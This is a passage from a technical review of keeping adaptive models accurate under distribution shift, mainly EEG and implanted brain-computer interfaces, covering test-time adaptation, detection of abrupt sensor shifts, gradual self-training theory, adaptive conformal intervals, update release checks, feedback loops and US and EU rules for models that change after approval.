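After alignment, every channel has the same average power and, on average, no two channels are correlated. Suppose two uncorrelated electrodes have average powers of 4 and 1. Alignment halves the first signal and leaves the second unchanged. If the first electrode's gel dries on a later day and its power falls to 1, alignment with a recomputed average leaves both signals unchanged, so the decoder receives signals of the same scale on both days.

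One noisy trial can distort an ordinary average. Riemannian alignment uses an average based on ratios instead of differences. For one channel with powers of 1 and 100 on two trials, the ordinary average is 50.5 and the Riemannian average is 10, so the noisy trial counts for less. When Li and colleagues replaced Riemannian alignment with ordinary alignment in their method, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on two datasets and by 9.4 points on a third.

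Like recomputed normalisation statistics, both versions can remove part of the useful signal when the mix of classes changes, for example if someone imagines mostly left-hand movements for a while.

### Adding classifiers when the inputs shift

Retraining after every trial may be unnecessary if the signal is stable for long stretches. In *Covariate shift estimation based adaptive ensemble learning for handling non-stationarity*, Raza, Rathee and colleagues (2019) add a classifier to an ensemble only when the inputs change.

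1. Predict the next trial's features with an exponentially weighted average, z(i) = λx(i) + (1 − λ)z(i − 1), where x(i) stands for the latest trial's features and λ is their weight.
2. Issue a warning if the prediction misses by more than a limit set during training.
3. Check the warning with Hotelling's test, a version of the t-test for several features at once, which compares the current trial with the training data.
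4. Give each new trial a pseudo-label from its nearest neighbours in the training data, counting closer neighbours more. Keep the trial only if the neighbours agree strongly enough.
5. When the test confirms a shift, add the kept trials to the training data, train a new linear classifier and let it vote with the earlier ones.

They tested this on recordings of nine people imagining left- or right-hand movements, training on one day and testing on another. On average, there were 10.8 warnings per person, of which the second test confirmed 5.6. Accuracy was 81.48%, compared with 80.86% when the ensemble gained a classifier every ten trials, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a second dataset, also of nine people, the accuracies were 74.65% and 74.26%, and the difference was just significant.

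The trigger's main benefit was therefore fewer updates. With 144 test trials per person in the first dataset, updating every ten trials would add about 14 classifiers instead of five or six. The ensemble improved accuracy more than the trigger did, since a single classifier updated at the same alarms reached 79.0% and 70.7%. Raza and colleagues did not report results for their own ensemble without updates, so the benefit of adapting at all is less clear. They also warn that the method may do worse over many sessions, when old classifiers would need replacing.

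### Online adaptation in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods update a neural network as each trial arrives. Duan and colleagues start from the training data's average covariance and add each new trial to it with an adjustable weight. They also update the network's normalisation statistics and train it on its own predicted probabilities. Across five public datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 3.6% for imagined movement and 4.9% for responses to flickering lights.

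*Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents MOPC, a method for adapting a population model to a new person. MOPC keeps the latest 24 trials and computes the alignment from those alone. It combines the predictions of five networks by vote on each trial. It then updates the normalisation layers of one network, taking the networks in turn, with a single training step that rewards confident predictions that stay the same when part of the signal is blanked out. It gives pseudo-labels more weight when similar trials in memory have the same label. An update takes 40 to 60 milliseconds.

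Li and colleagues begin with a personal model trained on data from one or more of the person's earlier days. During use, they update only the alignment, using a buffer of recent trials. Their classifier combines a network's features with the similarity between covariance matrices.

The table compares accuracy on recordings. Tent and CoTTA are the general test-time adaptation methods that can collapse on long image streams.

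| Study and data | Classes | Trained on | No adaptation | Tent | CoTTA | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 9 people | 2 | Other people | 76.3% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 54 people | 2 | Other people | 73.6% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Li and colleagues, 1 person, implanted grid | 4 | Own data, 3 days | 62.6% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
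| Li and colleagues, 9 people | 4 | Own data, 1 day | 68.2% | 60.1% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 7 people | 4 | Own data, 8 days | 52.5% | 44.9% | 53.2% | 54.1% |

Adaptation helped more when the model was trained on other people's data. With a personal model, Tent lowered accuracy on all three datasets and CoTTA lowered it on two. A population model has more room to improve, so an imperfect correction can still help it, but the same correction may do more harm than good to a model that already suits the person. Li and colleagues' improvement of 1.5 to 3 points overstates the value of adaptation, because their classifier differs from the plain network in other ways. They also shuffled the samples in two of their datasets, so those tests do not show how the method follows changes within a session.

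MOPC did little for people whose signals the population model could barely classify. Accuracy for one such person rose from 56.9% to 57.8%, while accuracy for a person who started at 88.8% rose to 96.9%. Removing the memory reduced accuracy the most, from 81.2% to 77.7% on the nine-person dataset. Accuracy was 80.6% with a memory of eight trials, and it also declined when the memory grew beyond 24 trials.

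The mix of movements also affected how much adaptation helped. When Zhang and colleagues removed half the trials of one class, MOPC's advantage over no adaptation shrank from 5.0 points to 2.1 with nine people, and from 5.4 to 3.8 with 54.

These results are for whole trials of one to four seconds, whereas a live interface has to give feedback continuously. *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang, 2025) adapts existing networks to produce an output 16 times a second from the latest second of signal. Consecutive one-second windows overlap by 94%, and computing the shared parts only once reduces training computation by a factor of about 12. The paper uses recordings of 133 people to study population models that give a new user feedback from the first trial, without a calibration session.

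A model can also be fine-tuned between sessions and then adapted during them. In *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues (2025) compared several fine-tuning strategies in a large group of users with multiple sessions each, and then added test-time adaptation. Earlier studies had typically followed one person with one strategy, which made it hard to tell whether a result would hold for others. Wimpff and colleagues recommend combining fine-tuning with test-time adaptation.

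### When the person and the model both change

None of the EEG tests above let users respond to the updated decoder. In live use, people learn from the feedback, and their brain activity changes as they practise, so a frozen decoder can go out of date. In co-adaptation, the operator updates the model while the person is still learning to control it.

*Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy...* (Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues, 2019) tested this live with 18 healthy beginners over four consecutive days. Participants imagined squeezing a ball with the left or right hand to aim a laser at spaceships in a video game. The game showed which hand to imagine, so every trial had a true label. The researchers refitted everyone's classifier during the first day. Nine participants then kept the same classifier, while the other nine got a new one after every run, trained on the latest two runs.

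From the start of day 2 to the end of day 4, accuracy rose by an average of 11.3 points in the group with classifier updates and fell by 2.3 in the group with a frozen classifier. Both groups lost accuracy overnight. The group with updates gained an average of 2.5 points from each run to the next within a day, which more than made up for the overnight losses, while the other group gained almost nothing between runs.

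Each new classifier used only two runs, so the improvement did not come from a growing training set. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues conclude that participants' brain activity had changed in a useful way. But the comparison starts with a classifier trained the day before and ends with one trained on the same day, so some of the 11.3-point improvement may come from fresher data rather than the participants' learning. The updated group also started lower, at 75.3% against 80.1% at the end of day 1, which left more room to improve.

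The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points in the updated group, and some of its members did not improve. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues excluded three people who scored below 70% on the first day, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners who struggle most.

In a mathematical model by Müller and colleagues, which Abu-Rmileh and colleagues cite, adapting the decoder too quickly or too slowly hinders the user's learning. If the decoder changes after every attempt, the same mental strategy can produce a different result each time, so the user has no stable behaviour to learn from. If it changes too slowly, the user has to practise with a decoder that no longer fits. Testing one update schedule over four days was not enough to find the best rate.

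## Abrupt changes in a person's signal

In simulation, small daily recalibrations kept a cursor decoder working for 60 days because each day's signal was close to the previous day's. A slipped sensor or a new drug can change the signal by the next session or the next reading, which leaves no intermediate data to recalibrate on.

### Causes

The causes differ in whether they change P(y|x), which is what a given reading indicates, and in how long they last.

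| Cause | What a given reading indicates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moved or replaced sensor | Usually changes | Until someone moves the sensor back or refits the model |
| Lost data packets | Changes during the loss, because gaps and filler values carry no information | Often seconds |
| New drug, illness or surgery | May change or stay the same | Days to permanent |
| Familiar actions in a new mix | Stays the same | As long as the new task |
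| New mental strategy | Changes | As long as the person keeps using it |

A sedative that only makes drowsy readings more common causes covariate shift. A drug that prevents seizures causes concept drift, because it makes a seizure less likely after the same reading. A changed task can cause either. Cecotti and colleagues report that a different display or kind of feedback can alter brain responses even when the core task stays the same.

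Researchers usually class a moved EEG headset as covariate shift, but by the strict definition it is often concept drift. Suppose a sensor's readings average −1 when someone imagines moving a foot and +1 when they imagine moving a hand, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each case. Both are equally common, and the model classifies any reading above 0 as "hand". A reading of 0.2 has a 99% probability of being "hand". If the sensor slips and adds 0.5 to every reading, that probability falls to about 0.1%. The person's brain activity has not changed, so moving the sensor back would correct the problem.

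### Five small steps or one large one

Suppose the operator retrains this model on its own labels. The model labels a large batch of new readings, and the operator moves the threshold to the midpoint between the average "foot" reading and the average "hand" reading.

After the shift of 0.5, the true averages are −0.5 and 1.5. About 5% of foot readings now lie above the old threshold, so the model labels them "hand". Nearly all the other labels are correct, and retraining moves the threshold to 0.45, close to the best value of 0.5. After four more shifts of the same size, each followed by retraining, the threshold is 2.42, the best value is 2.5, and the error is below 0.1%.

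A single shift of 2.5 produces the same final averages, 1.5 and 3.5. But the average foot reading is now five standard deviations above the old threshold, so the model labels everything "hand" and is wrong half the time. More unlabelled data will not help, because the model cannot compute a midpoint without any "foot" labels.

The new readings still form two distinct clusters, so a different method, subtracting their average of 2.5 from every reading, would restore the original accuracy. That works only if the mix of movements is the same as in training. If 90% of the new readings came from hand movements, the average would be 3.3, and the corrected model would have an error of 23%. The mix can also be uneven by chance just after a jump, when the operator has few trials. Even if both movements are equally likely, ten trials split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. *Rectifying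 Geometric Misalignment* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out the same weakness in Riemannian alignment of EEG, which implicitly assumes balanced classes.

### The theory of gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed this kind of retraining, which they call gradual self-training. In the notation of a later analysis, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), each new model fits the previous model's labels on the latest unlabelled batch S:

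$$h_t = \arg\min_{f}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),\,h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

Let γ be the margin, the distance that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the data. Let ρ be the size of a step, measured as the furthest that any reading has to move to turn a class's old distribution into its new one. If ρ is smaller than γ and the class shares stay the same, Kumar and colleagues prove that

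$$\text{new loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\times\text{old loss} + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error}$$

where α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of the same kind could achieve on the new data. The loss counts a reading in part if it is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin.

In the example, a margin of 0.6 gives an initial loss of about 0.02. A step of 0.5 can multiply this by up to 12, so the bound on the loss is about 0.28 after one step and gives no guarantee after two. The model stays accurate through all five steps, so the bound is very loose for data like these. The theorem does not cover the jump of 2.5, because that would require a margin above 2.5 and the average reading is only 1 from the threshold.

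This pessimism is unavoidable without further assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss doubles every two steps. Even with no shift, one round of self-training can double a model's loss. But if each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud and unlabelled data are unlimited, a classifier that starts near the best one stays the best, provided that the clouds stay far enough apart and move little at each step. For a rotation, this condition allows at most about 14° per step. Larger steps may still work, but the proof does not cover them.

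The experiments compared gradual self-training with three alternatives on three datasets. The first contained simulated clusters of points drawn from normal distributions. The second contained handwritten digits rotated by up to 60°, with labels only for those rotated by 5° or less. The third contained American school portraits, with labels up to 1935 and a test on portraits from 1969–1973. The table shows accuracy on the final data.

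| Method | Simulated clouds | Rotated digits | School portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On the digits, the order of the data mattered far more than the amount. Pooling all the intermediate pictures raised accuracy by only 6 points, while using them in order of rotation raised it by 56.

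Regularisation and training on definite labels instead of probabilities also mattered. Regularisation here means restricting the model so that it has to keep a margin. Without it, a model that already fits its own labels need not move its boundary, and accuracy on the digits in a separate run fell from 83.8% to 45.8%. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* treats the use of definite labels as a small modification, but in the same run, using probabilities cut accuracy to 44.1%.

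A change can look gradual and still consist of large steps. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate pictures with a mixture of barely rotated digits and digits rotated by 55° to 60°, and steadily increased the share of the second kind. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, no better than training on the final data directly. An electrode that loses contact more and more often would produce a similar pattern, because the share of bad readings rises slowly but each bad reading is far from a good one.

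### The limit at about 90 degrees

Wilson and colleagues found a similar limit in T5's recordings. Factor-analysis stabilisation, ADAN and PRI-T all did badly when his tuning had rotated far between two sessions, and they seemed to fail completely beyond roughly 90°. At that angle, PRI-T can infer almost nothing about the targets from the old decoder's output, and few channels may have kept the tuning that stabilisation relies on.

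These rotations built up over months or years. But each method had data from only the first and last sessions, so it had to handle the whole change in one step, as it would after a sudden jump. T5's decoders from sessions one to two weeks apart differed by a median of 71°, so a sudden change could reach the limit without being much larger than two weeks of ordinary drift.

The limit may be somewhat higher in live use, where the person can correct for the decoder's errors, but these corrections cannot help once the decoder's output no longer depends on what the person intends.

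### A decoder that became useful again

A large change can also partly reverse, as it did when T5's frozen decoder recovered on day 28. Pun and colleagues measured how much of his brain activity still followed the pattern that had distinguished movement directions on the first day. That pattern accounted for 42.2% of the variance at first, then as little as 2.9%, and 11.3% on day 28. This partial return was enough to make the old decoder useful again. A recovery does not show that the problem is over, however. T11, the other participant, also recovered briefly on day 93, but a week later his control was close to random, and it stayed poor.

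### A headset in the wrong place

*Unsupervised Detection of Covariate Shift Due to Changes in EEG Headset Position* (Germano, Sciaraffa and colleagues, 2023) measured how displaced electrodes affect a model that estimates mental workload. Nine men did easy and hard versions of a flight-simulator task, and the researchers trained a random forest to identify the version from the men's EEG. They simulated displacement by testing the model using neighbouring electrodes, a different reference electrode (the one against which EEG measures every voltage), or both. The table shows accuracy after averaging the model's predictions over different lengths of time. Guessing would give 50%.

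| Electrodes used for testing | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Original, with a different reference | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Neighbouring | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Neighbouring, with a different reference | 64% | 63% | 63% |

Averaging for longer helped with the original electrodes but hardly at all with the displaced ones. This suggests that displacement mainly causes systematic errors, which averaging does not remove. The 93% may be inflated, because the model's training data also came from the original electrodes.

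Germano and colleagues used an isolation forest to detect a displaced headset without labels. This method repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and flags readings that are isolated after unusually few splits. They trained it on data from the correct position and measured the share of new readings that it flagged. Fifteen seconds of signal were enough to detect a shift, and the model was less accurate when the share was higher. They found this both in the simulated displacements and in a second experiment, where ten people wore a headset that had been taken off and repositioned as a non-expert might.

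*Single-Subject Unsupervised Detection of Covariate Shift in EEG* (Germano, Ronca and colleagues, 2025), a later pilot study, found that 20 seconds of signal were enough to detect every displacement tested in nine of ten participants. In the tenth, the method missed two of the three displacements.

The detector also responds to changes other than displacement. In the 2023 experiment it flagged more readings during the hard task than during the easy one, with the same electrodes. Someone who begins a shift with difficult work could therefore get a false warning about the headset. Comparing recordings made at rest would reduce this problem.

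Rest recordings can also help to correct the signal. Let m₁ and s₁ be a channel's mean and standard deviation at rest with the headset in its new position, and m₂ and s₂ the same figures from the original position. Germano and colleagues transformed each new value x into

$$x' = m_2 + (x-m_1)\,\frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

If a channel used to average 10 at rest with a standard deviation of 2, and now averages 16 with a standard deviation of 4, the correction changes a new reading of 20 to 12. The mix of tasks cannot distort this correction, because the person is not doing any tasks while at rest. The correction assumes that the person's resting brain activity has not changed, but a new drug could change it. It also treats each channel separately, so it cannot separate signals that have mixed between channels. In 2023 the correction seemed to reduce the loss only under certain conditions.

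None of these experiments tested a model before and after a new drug, an illness, an operation or the replacement of an implant. The effects could be smaller or larger than those of a displaced headset and could develop over days.

### Faults and the time of a change

Retraining is the wrong response to a temporary fault, because the old model will work again when the fault ends. MINDFUL is Pun and colleagues' label-free measure of how far brain signals have moved from a reference. It rose sharply at several points in T11's recordings, as did his cursor's errors. These spikes came from trials in which the wireless link lost more than 5% of its data packets or the recorded signal was more than eight standard deviations from its mean. The rises in MINDFUL did reflect worse control, but a decoder retrained on those trials would have learned from corrupted data.

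MINDFUL uses a 60-second window, so even a brief fault can affect the score for up to a minute. Packet loss and extreme amplitudes are easy to check for directly, and an operator can exclude the affected data before computing the score. When Pun and colleagues did this, the score still correlated strongly with T11's errors.

If a change lasts, the operator needs to know when it happened to avoid mixing old and new data. Change-point detection divides a recording into the segments that best fit the data, with a penalty for each extra segment. Suppose a channel has a variance of 1 for 100 samples and then 4 for the next 100. For normally distributed data, the misfit of a segment of n samples with variance v is n ln v, apart from a constant. One segment with the average variance of 2.5 has a misfit of about 183, while two segments have a total of about 139. Splitting the recording is worthwhile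 if the penalty is below about 45.

With many channels, the method has to estimate how they vary together, and 64 channels have 2,080 distinct variances and covariances. Matencio, Truong and Oudre (2025), in *Covariance Change Point Detection for Graph Signals*, use a graph of which sensors are related to reduce this number to 64, provided the signals fit the graph's assumptions. They report that their method needs very little computation and has competitive accuracy on synthetic and real data. Cecotti and colleagues recommend this approach for abrupt shifts in EEG. However, it finds when a change happened without correcting for it, and a displaced headset could break the assumed relations between sensors.

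### How to respond

These findings suggest the following response to a sudden loss of accuracy or a sharp rise in a drift score:

1. Check for a fault. Look for lost packets, dead channels and impossible amplitudes, and adjust the sensor if the person can reach it.
2. Pause all updates that use the model's own labels, and restore the last version from before the change.
3. If the signal is sound but still different, correct it with a short rest recording and then try stored earlier models.
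4. If none of them works, switch to a population model.
5. Ask the person for a short labelled session as soon as it is practical.

The first two steps are best done together, because updates can do damage while the operator is still looking for a fault. A short pause does little harm. Wilson and colleagues note that neurons' average firing rates can change within minutes, but their tuning usually changes over days. An operator can therefore pause updates to the decoder's weights for an hour and still correct the averages. The case for pausing comes from the one-jump example and from image classifiers that collapsed while training on their own mistakes. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Pun and colleagues tested a pause after a sudden change.

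Storing old models takes little memory, since a linear decoder from T5's 192 channels to a two-dimensional cursor velocity has only 384 weights. Choosing between them is harder. Pun and colleagues found that pairs of sessions with similar signals also tended to have similar tuning, with correlations between divergence and tuning similarity of −0.81 in T11 and −0.78 in T5. An operator could therefore start with the model from the session whose signals are closest to today's. Pun and colleagues did not test this use, and it would fail if P(y|x) had changed while the signals looked the same.

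A few labelled trials give a more direct test, but trying many models on the same few trials is risky. If ten useless models each guess between two answers on ten trials, and their errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets eight or more right. The operator should retest the best-scoring model on fresh trials.

A population model has the advantage of not depending on the person's earlier signal. How well it works without personal data varies greatly, as the results for muscle signals showed. It also cannot compensate for a broken sensor, and there may be no suitable population model for implants, because each array records different neurons.

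A labelled session has the strongest support, because it is the only step that reveals a change in P(y|x) directly. It can also need very little data. After the jump of 2.5 in the example, one labelled foot reading and one labelled hand reading would be enough to set a new threshold with an expected error of about 0.3%. A decoder with hundreds of inputs needs more, but if the person can easily provide a minute or two of labelled data, it makes sense to ask for it before trying old models. The order above suits people who find calibration tiring, and devices whose labels nobody can produce on demand. For example, after a change of medication, the user of a seizure detector may have to rely on a population model for weeks until there are enough new seizures to refit the personal model.

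## Running an adaptive model: uncertainty, updates and approval

A change in the data makes a model's predictions worse and can also make their stated uncertainty wrong. For example, a glucose model might predict 8 millimoles per litre, with an interval from 6.5 to 9.5 that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After a change of medication, an interval of the same width might contain the true value only 60% of the time.

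### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's recent errors. For example, an operator might take the 90th smallest of the last 100 absolute errors, say 1.5, and report each new prediction plus or minus 1.5. About 90% of these intervals will contain the true value if old and new cases are exchangeable, but a change in the data distribution breaks that assumption.

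Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval as labels arrive. Let a be the target miss rate and a_t the working miss rate at step t, so that the interval uses the error at the 1 − a_t point of the sorted list. Let err_t be 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. After each label, the method sets

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(a - \text{err}_t)$$

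where g is a step size. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a miss lowers a_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss cancels nine hits, so a_t holds steady only if one interval in ten misses.

If a_t falls below 0, the interval covers every possible value, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty. The first kind can't miss and the second can't hit, so a_t never strays further than g outside the range from 0 to 1. It follows that after T steps

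$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - a\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+g}{g\,T}$$

This holds for any data. If a_t starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T. The guarantee is weak at first. After 1,000 labels the miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, but after 10,000 it must lie between 9.1% and 10.9%.

If the person's glucose changes so abruptly that 12 intervals in a row miss, the working rate a_t drops from 0.1 to −0.008. The next interval then covers every possible value, which is correct but doesn't help in choosing an insulin dose. Each hit raises a_t by 0.001, so it returns to zero after eight hits. If all the stored errors date from before the change, the next interval misses again, and the method begins repeating a cycle of nine intervals that cover everything and one that misses. This gives exactly the promised 10% miss rate, but none of the intervals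 is useful.

Refreshing the stored errors avoids this. If the operator keeps the latest 100 errors and every new error is larger than every old one, the interval reaches the size of the new errors after six misses. With a fixed miss rate of 0.1, this would take 11 misses.

The method needs the true value for every prediction. A glucose sensor supplies it within the hour, but other labels come late, and the method then overshoots. If labels arrive 100 cases late in the example with old stored errors, the first 112 intervals after the change all miss, and only 12 of those misses have been reported by then. The other 100 reports then push a_t down to about −0.9. Each hit adds only 0.001, so the intervals cover everything for about 1,000 cases.

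Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with g = 0.005. They plotted four for which a fixed miss rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, in the 2008 financial crisis. For these four, adaptive coverage averaged over two years at a time stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, although a two-year average can hide a bad month. The method also did well on the other eight stocks.

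An average over all cases can hide other failures. If a glucose model's intervals miss 5% of the time by day and 30% at night, and a fifth of the readings are at night, the overall miss rate is 10%. An operator who cares about performance at night has to track the night miss rate separately.

### How fast the interval should react

With a large g, the intervals adapt quickly but swing between too wide and too narrow. A very small g behaves much like a fixed miss rate. In Gibbs and Candès's analysis, the best g is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal working rate moves per step, which an operator doesn't know. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), limits how far the working rate strays from the ideal without requiring the operator to know the size of the shift, even if that size varies over time.

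Stored errors cause another delay, because earlier versions of the model made them. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all of them whenever a label arrives. They refit the model to a recent window, then work out the error it would have made on each case if that case had been left out. For some models, including kernel ridge regression, this takes no further refitting:

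$$\text{error without case } i = \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - S_{ii}}$$

Here f is the refitted model, and S_ii measures how strongly the outcome of case i influences its own fitted value. If the model's error on a case is 2 and S_ii is 0.2, the recomputed error is 2.5. In tests on synthetic and real data, coverage was close to the target and the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods. Most deep networks have no such formula, so the method can't be applied to them directly.

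A strict long-run guarantee also makes intervals fluctuate unnecessarily when nothing is changing. Over a million cases, even a perfect 90% interval would typically have about 300 more or fewer misses than the expected 100,000, purely by chance. With the settings above, adaptive conformal inference always keeps the count within 91 of the expected number, so it has to keep adjusting its intervals to offset chance variation.

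Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this is avoidable. Suppose a guarantee limits the excess or shortfall of misses after T cases to κT^(1−β), where κ is a constant. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, a limit that never grows. On stable data, the smallest total deviation from correct coverage that any method can guarantee is then on the order of

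$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)}$$

Up to β = 1/2, this is the same rate as for ordinary conformal prediction, so the guarantee has essentially no downside. At β = 1, the total deviation grows as fast as T, so the average deviation per case never shrinks. Making g smaller over time helps but isn't optimal, because at β = 1/2 the total deviation still grows as T^(3/4). Gui and colleagues reach the best rate by using ordinary conformal intervals and overriding them only when the count of misses is about to exceed the limit.

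Their result concerns stable data, and I would not read it as a reason to loosen the guarantee everywhere.

A guarantee with β = 1/2 and κ = 1 allows 100 excess misses after 10,000 quiet cases, whereas a constant step of 0.01 responds to an abrupt change within a dozen misses. If the signal can jump, the faster response is probably worth some needless fluctuation.

### Checking and releasing an update

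Intervals that suddenly widen are a reason to refit the model, but the refitted model can be worse in ways that don't show up in recent data. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 images from another. AUC rose by 0.075 on average at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. Someone who tested only on the new hospital's images would have missed the decline. The same can happen over time if a model updated on summer data becomes less accurate in winter.

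A careful release has these steps:

1. Set the tests and pass marks before training the candidate, and keep the test cases out of training.
2. Score the candidate on recent labelled cases, on stored cases from earlier periods and on important subgroups.
3. Compare it with the original model as well as the current one. If each update may lose 0.01 of AUC against its predecessor, ten updates can lose 0.10 without any of them failing.
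4. Run the candidate beside the current model on live inputs, without acting on its outputs.
5. Store every version with its preprocessing and normalisation statistics, and record which version made each prediction.
6. Decide in advance what will trigger a return to the previous version, and who can order it.

Several of these steps, including the comparison with both earlier versions, match what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends to manufacturers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). If a candidate fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asks how developers will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

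Running two models side by side can quickly show which is better, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. After the warning device's concept drift, the old rule warns on high readings and the candidate never warns. In 100 labelled cases they disagree on about 20, and the candidate is right on about 16 of those. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. After the switch, the operator can keep running the old model without acting on its output, and use the same comparison to decide when to roll back.

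Automatic updates leave no time for a person to review each step, so they need limits, which the FDA suggests manufacturers define. One limit could cap the share of answers on a fixed set of reference cases that a single update may change, for example at 2%. Another could cap the total change since a person last approved a version, because many small updates can add up to a large change. These limits will also block a correct response to an abrupt change in the data. In that case, the operator should fall back on a stored or population model and ask for labels.

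*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the release of an updated model for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated model had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. Before deploying it, the developers also checked that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups.

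### Feedback loops

All these checks assume that the labels would have been the same whichever model was running. That assumption fails when people act on a model's output.

Suppose that an event follows 60% of the device's high readings when it gives no warning, and that warnings let the wearer prevent two-thirds of these events. The record then shows events after only 20% of high readings. These figures match the concept drift example, but here the device caused the change. A model refitted to this record would never warn, and its expected error would be 0.12. Once the warnings stopped, events would again follow 60% of high readings. The share of all readings followed by an event would rise from 12% to 20%, making the error 0.20. The next refit would bring the warnings back. A side-by-side test would not catch the mistake, because its labels also come from a period when the wearer was heeding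 warnings.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, demonstrated a loop of this kind with police records from Oakland, California. They ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on the city's recorded drug offences. The algorithm directed patrols mainly to areas where the police had already recorded many offences, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. They then assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those records added, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same areas relative to the rest of the city. Because the patrols were simulated, the study shows how the loop works but not how strong it is in practice.

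A loop can also be helpful, as the co-adaptation in Abu-Rmileh and colleagues' live experiment seems to have been.

The operator's best protection is to record what the model did and whether anyone acted on it. Where it is safe, the operator can also withhold the action in a small random share of cases. If the device stayed silent on 5% of high readings, 1,000 readings would include about ten high readings without a warning, and events would follow about six of them. A lender can similarly grant a few randomly chosen loans that its model would refuse. Nobody could justify withholding warnings of seizures, so for such devices the operator has to rely on the record of who acted.

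### US rules for models that change after approval

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Significant changes have generally needed a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes its intended changes when it first applies and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

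The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed the final version of December 2024. A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission.

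The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Under the 2024 text, departing from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize such devices. Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have also had to follow a revised quality-system rule based on the international standard ISO 13485.

The 2024 text covers models that update automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA will consider plans for them but regards them as more complex, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them before applying. A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals or for individual patients, if it states what would justify them, so a personal model could qualify in principle. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does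 not give general permission to learn without supervision.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original model's. A retrained model that meets this test can go into use without a new submission, but the manufacturer has to make one if it wants to advertise that the model can also predict instability before it begins.

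### EU rules

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after any "substantial modification". Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two uncertainties. The Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, and "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

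Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

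### How many approved devices change

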